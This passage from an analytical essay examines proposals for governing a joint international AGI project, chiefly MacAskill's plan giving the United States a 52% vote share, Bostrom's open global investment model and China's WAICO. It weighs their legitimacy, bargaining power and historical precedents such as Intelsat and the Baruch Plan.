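Under Bostrom's alternative, "open global investment", one or more companies would build AGI, and people, investment funds and governments around the world would be encouraged to buy shares. Shares would carry votes, but not necessarily the same number. He illustrates this with three classes of share that carry the same right to profits but one, ten or 1,000 votes per share. If investors held 99% of the shares, all in the lowest class, and a founder held the remaining 1% in the highest, the founder would have 91% of the votes.

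The allocation of power would therefore depend on who could buy the class of shares with the most votes. Bostrom suggests giving these shares to "key parties" or restricting them to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. He also mentions a possible limit on any one foreign country's investment, such as 20%. If some classes carried more votes per share than others, a limit on shares would do little to limit voting power unless it also applied to votes.

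If the company were based in the United States, the American government could block a decision without owning any shares, because it could use ordinary law to stop the company from releasing a product or training a more advanced model. Other governments could regulate the company's products only in their own markets, and they would have no guaranteed votes. American investors might also hold considerable power, since Bostrom notes that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the voting rights in the large American companies of the S&P 500.

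Bostrom suggests a more precise form of shared shutdown switch than MacAskill's to discourage the United States from seizing the company. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the American data centres. The machines would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If MacAskill's eight allies held the keys and the machines needed three messages, any six allies could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not. The designers could change the number of messages required, which would let them set the strength of the allies' collective veto separately from the allies' shareholdings.

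China has meanwhile founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and global governance. It is not a project to build AGI. Its priorities include training, joint research and wider access to AI in developing countries, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. None of MacAskill's nine founders is among the 37 members SESEC lists. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the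 agreement.

A Council makes the organisation's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC does not describe how the Council votes. The founding conference listed equality among the organisation's principles, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. That principle would fit one vote per country, but it does not rule out a veto, since the UN Charter also proclaims the equality of its members and gives five of them a veto.

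## Is a guaranteed US majority legitimate, and would other countries accept it?

Under MacAskill's plan, the project's rules would affect countries that never joined. A non-member that trained a frontier model without permission would lose access to AI-related trade. The members would decide whether it had broken the rule, and its people would have little or no say in either the rule or that decision. The US majority adds to the problem because even the other members would have no power on ordinary matters.

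The objection becomes much more serious if the first AGI project turns into a de facto world government, the scenario in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Under the most obvious arrangement, the project's governing board would have the final say on the model spec, and so would control the AGI and, by default, any systems the project built later. AGI might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. If the explosion were large enough, the project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military and take control of resources in space. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it might choose to.

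Forethought does not claim this will happen. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of it happens inside the project. If it did happen, a vote on the model spec would resemble a vote on a constitution for the whole world. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population.

A coalition would also be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country. Other governments might stop one country by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. A coalition would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

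### The case for a coalition with weighted votes

Forethought nevertheless concludes that the world-government scenario strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies with weighted votes. It holds this view tentatively and does not claim that such a coalition is the best choice overall.

One argument is that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship. A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong version of the note, assumes a 20% chance that a democratic country's leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If n leaders had to cooperate, the chance would be 0.2^n, or 0.16% for four countries.

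Under MacAskill's plan, ordinary decisions lack this protection because the United States can make them alone, so the chance stays at 20%. For major decisions, the United States needs the support of any five of its eight allies. If the leaders' aims are independent, the chance that the American leader and at least five allied leaders all want an autocracy is about 0.2%. But their aims may not be independent. A reader replying to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* on the EA Forum argues that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. One political movement could therefore win power in several member countries at once. Allied leaders might also give in to American pressure without wanting an autocracy. Even so, the model is a good argument for the number of founding countries, though not for a 52% US share.

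Forethought also argues that including every country would add little moral diversity. Moving from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This doesn't address the objection that the people left out would be ruled without their consent. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. That could be a reason to exclude some governments, but not those of France or Sweden, which MacAskill also leaves out of his group of founding countries.

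The argument against equal votes is that they would give people in small countries far too much power. Among the nine founders, each New Zealander would have about 64 times the voting weight of each American. MacAskill's shares are also unequal by this measure, but they favor Americans. The United States has about 45% of the founders' population and would get 78% of their votes, so each American would have more than four times the weight of each person in the allied countries.

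Forethought prefers fixed voting weights to ones that follow population, because AGI might let a country gain voting power by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise more children. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time.

### Criticism of the plan and MacAskill's reply

Few people have responded publicly to the plan. Most of the direct criticism comes from web forum readers, and no government or scholar in Europe, China or the Global South appears to have published a reply. Among published authors, Bostrom comes closest to replying when he argues that his open investment model would be more inclusive and practical than plans modelled on Intelsat.

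The harshest critic, a LessWrong reader, called the Forethought plan a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes". The reader gave Five Eyes a 67% share that actually belongs to all nine founders, and MacAskill intends the arrangement to be temporary, but neither correction does much to weaken the objection for anyone outside the founding group. The reader expects China to demand more say and Europe to be wary after the dispute over Greenland. The reader also thinks South America and the Middle East would not want to be subject to a country that has overthrown South American governments and bombed the Middle East.

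Another reader, replying to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, distrusts any AGI that governments run, because officials might use it for their own benefit and democratic institutions have never had to restrain people who could gain so much power so quickly. A LessWrong reader of the Forethought plan points out that private development has a similar problem. One company might pull far ahead, and even if several companies kept pace with each other, their chief executives could all be Americans with similar politics.

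In the Forethought note, MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he isn't happy about it. He considers the plan more legitimate than a US government project but less legitimate than a UN-led one. He defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries meaningful influence over AGI, assuming the United States would not accept less power. If the United States would accept less, this defence fails, because a fairer arrangement would also be feasible.

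### Would the United States accept less than a majority?

US allies have much more to bargain with than they had in 1964, when the United States could build the satellites without them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Allies could withhold chips or machines, or sell them to China instead. They could also close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival, as European governments did in aircraft with Airbus. In the Forethought note, MacAskill concedes that many of these threats are very unlikely today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all their power. He also recommends that the allies form a coalition before negotiating with Washington.

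This bargaining power has limits. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is in Taiwan, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate. Forethought's 2025 Intelsat study adds that the allies would lose much of their leverage if the United States developed its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to build AGI.

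MacAskill uses these threats to explain why the United States might join a project it would largely control. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because he asks so little of the United States. He does not examine whether a united group of allies could use the same threats to get a better deal.

The United States has accepted less than a majority of the votes at Intelsat, from 1973, and at the IMF, where it kept a veto over the most important changes. But neither body controlled a technology as militarily important as AGI.

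The Trump administration has rejected international control of AI altogether. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, stated this position at the UN Security Council in September 2025 and again at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. If Washington refuses every joint project, a 52% US voting share is no more feasible than 45%. MacAskill wants a plan ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. But an event big enough to make Washington want a joint project could also change the share it would accept, so its current attitude is weak evidence for giving it 52%.

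### Would other countries join?

MacAskill expects other countries to join because they would have almost no control over AGI if the United States built it alone. This is plausible for close allies, some of which already belong to organisations with weighted votes. According to Forethought's survey of international organisations, Britain has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Netherlands about 1%. But China, the bank's largest member, has only around a quarter of the votes, far short of a majority, and losing a vote about a loan is much less dangerous than losing one about AGI.

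China would get a much worse deal. It would have to give up training frontier models independently and accept a minority vote in a project that its main rival controlled. Even if it bought the entire 23% of equity for sale, it could not block a major decision alone, and it would not be counted among the founders.

A LessWrong reader compares the Forethought note's plan with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control. The reader blames the Baruch Plan's failure on a race that had already begun. Voting rules also contributed. The United States wanted to remove the veto over punishments for violators, but the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in the UN and refused. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

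Governments might also join a body they consider unfair if staying out would leave them worse off. When some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major trading powers left it and created the World Trade Organization under a new treaty. Countries that wanted to keep the benefits of trading with them had to sign. Some complained of coercion, but Forethought's survey reports that they had little choice. MacAskill's plan would apply similar pressure by cutting uncooperative countries off from AI-related trade. If most of the world joined under those conditions, that would be weak evidence that they thought the voting rules were legitimate.

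Members would also have to trust the United States to keep its promises. Criticising Bostrom's model in *AI #132 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any government would keep a promise not to nationalise AI companies if AGI were advancing rapidly. He cites the American government's treatment of Intel, the chipmaker in which it took a stake in 2025. The same doubt applies to a voting agreement that limits American power.

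### The promise of new terms

A temporary American majority would be easier to accept than a permanent one. The draft treaty requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought argues that people will be better at designing a world government once they have had more time to think and AGI to help them.

The five-year period could start very late, because AI might transform science and warfare years before it met MacAskill's demanding definition of AGI. If members disagreed about whether AI had met the definition, an expert committee would decide. MacAskill does not specify who would appoint the committee, and appointing it is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could probably do so alone.

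Intelsat shows that a temporary majority can end. Talks on permanent rules began in 1969, and Japan and Australia later proposed the compromise that became the basis for the 1971 treaty. But both sides had signed in 1964 expecting the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Americans cared most about early decisions, such as the type of satellite, so they were willing to give up some influence later. According to Forethought's 2025 study, the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AGI grows.

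That could easily happen if AI systems speed up AI research. The project might also have all the chips it needed by the time of the talks, so the allies could no longer gain much by threatening to withhold supplies. They would then be renegotiating from a weaker position than when they signed, the opposite of what happened at Intelsat.

MacAskill does not say what would happen if the talks failed. If the old rules stayed in force, as they did at Intelsat, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every proposal. If the treaty lapsed, the allies would lose their votes while half of the project's computing power remained in the United States. Either way, the United States could benefit from deadlock. The treaty could instead reduce the American vote share automatically if the talks failed, which would give the United States a reason to compromise. But this would work only if the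 allies could still enforce the reduction, and in Forethought's world-government scenario they might not be able to.

### Evidence on voting rules and legitimacy

In *Who performs better?*, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) used a survey in which about 1,000 delegates to 49 international organisations rated their own organisation's legitimacy and ability to solve problems. Legitimacy ratings were higher in regional organisations than in global ones, and higher where non-state actors had access to decision-making. They also rose with deliberative practices, in which delegates try to persuade one another through argument.

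Forethought's summary of the survey associates consensus rules with lower ratings for problem-solving, but mentions no link between voting rules and legitimacy. This is weak evidence that governments can accept unequal votes. The delegates were judging organisations that their governments had already joined, whereas the strongest objections to MacAskill's plan come from people it would leave out. The survey also can't show that any of these features caused the higher ratings.

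*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) examines the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Being a bank or fund raised the estimated probability that an organisation's founders would choose weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and having a major power among the founders raised it by eight. A focus on international security raised the estimated probability of unanimity by 48 points. A joint AGI project would resemble a fund because it would need huge investments, but it would also affect its members' security, so these results don't clearly predict whether its founders would choose weighted voting or unanimity.

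The data show which rules governments chose, but not whether anyone considered them legitimate. They also omit organisations that governments discussed but never created, so they cannot show how often a demand for weighted votes ended negotiations. Blake and Payton expect members with few votes to be less likely to obey decisions they oppose, but did not measure compliance. Compliance would matter greatly for a ban on independent frontier training. No organisation in either study had a monopoly on a technology comparable to AGI.

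### MacAskill's doubts about a joint project

MacAskill tentatively thinks a joint project is the best feasible option, but he worries that it would be slow, make poor decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. In a footnote to the Forethought note, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that a "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more chips, would be fairly limited. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

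A limited intelligence explosion would make the legitimacy objection less serious, because the first AGI project would have a smaller lead and less chance of becoming a world government. But it would weaken the case for a joint project, because governments would have less reason to centralise AGI development and it would be harder to justify punishing countries that trained their own models.
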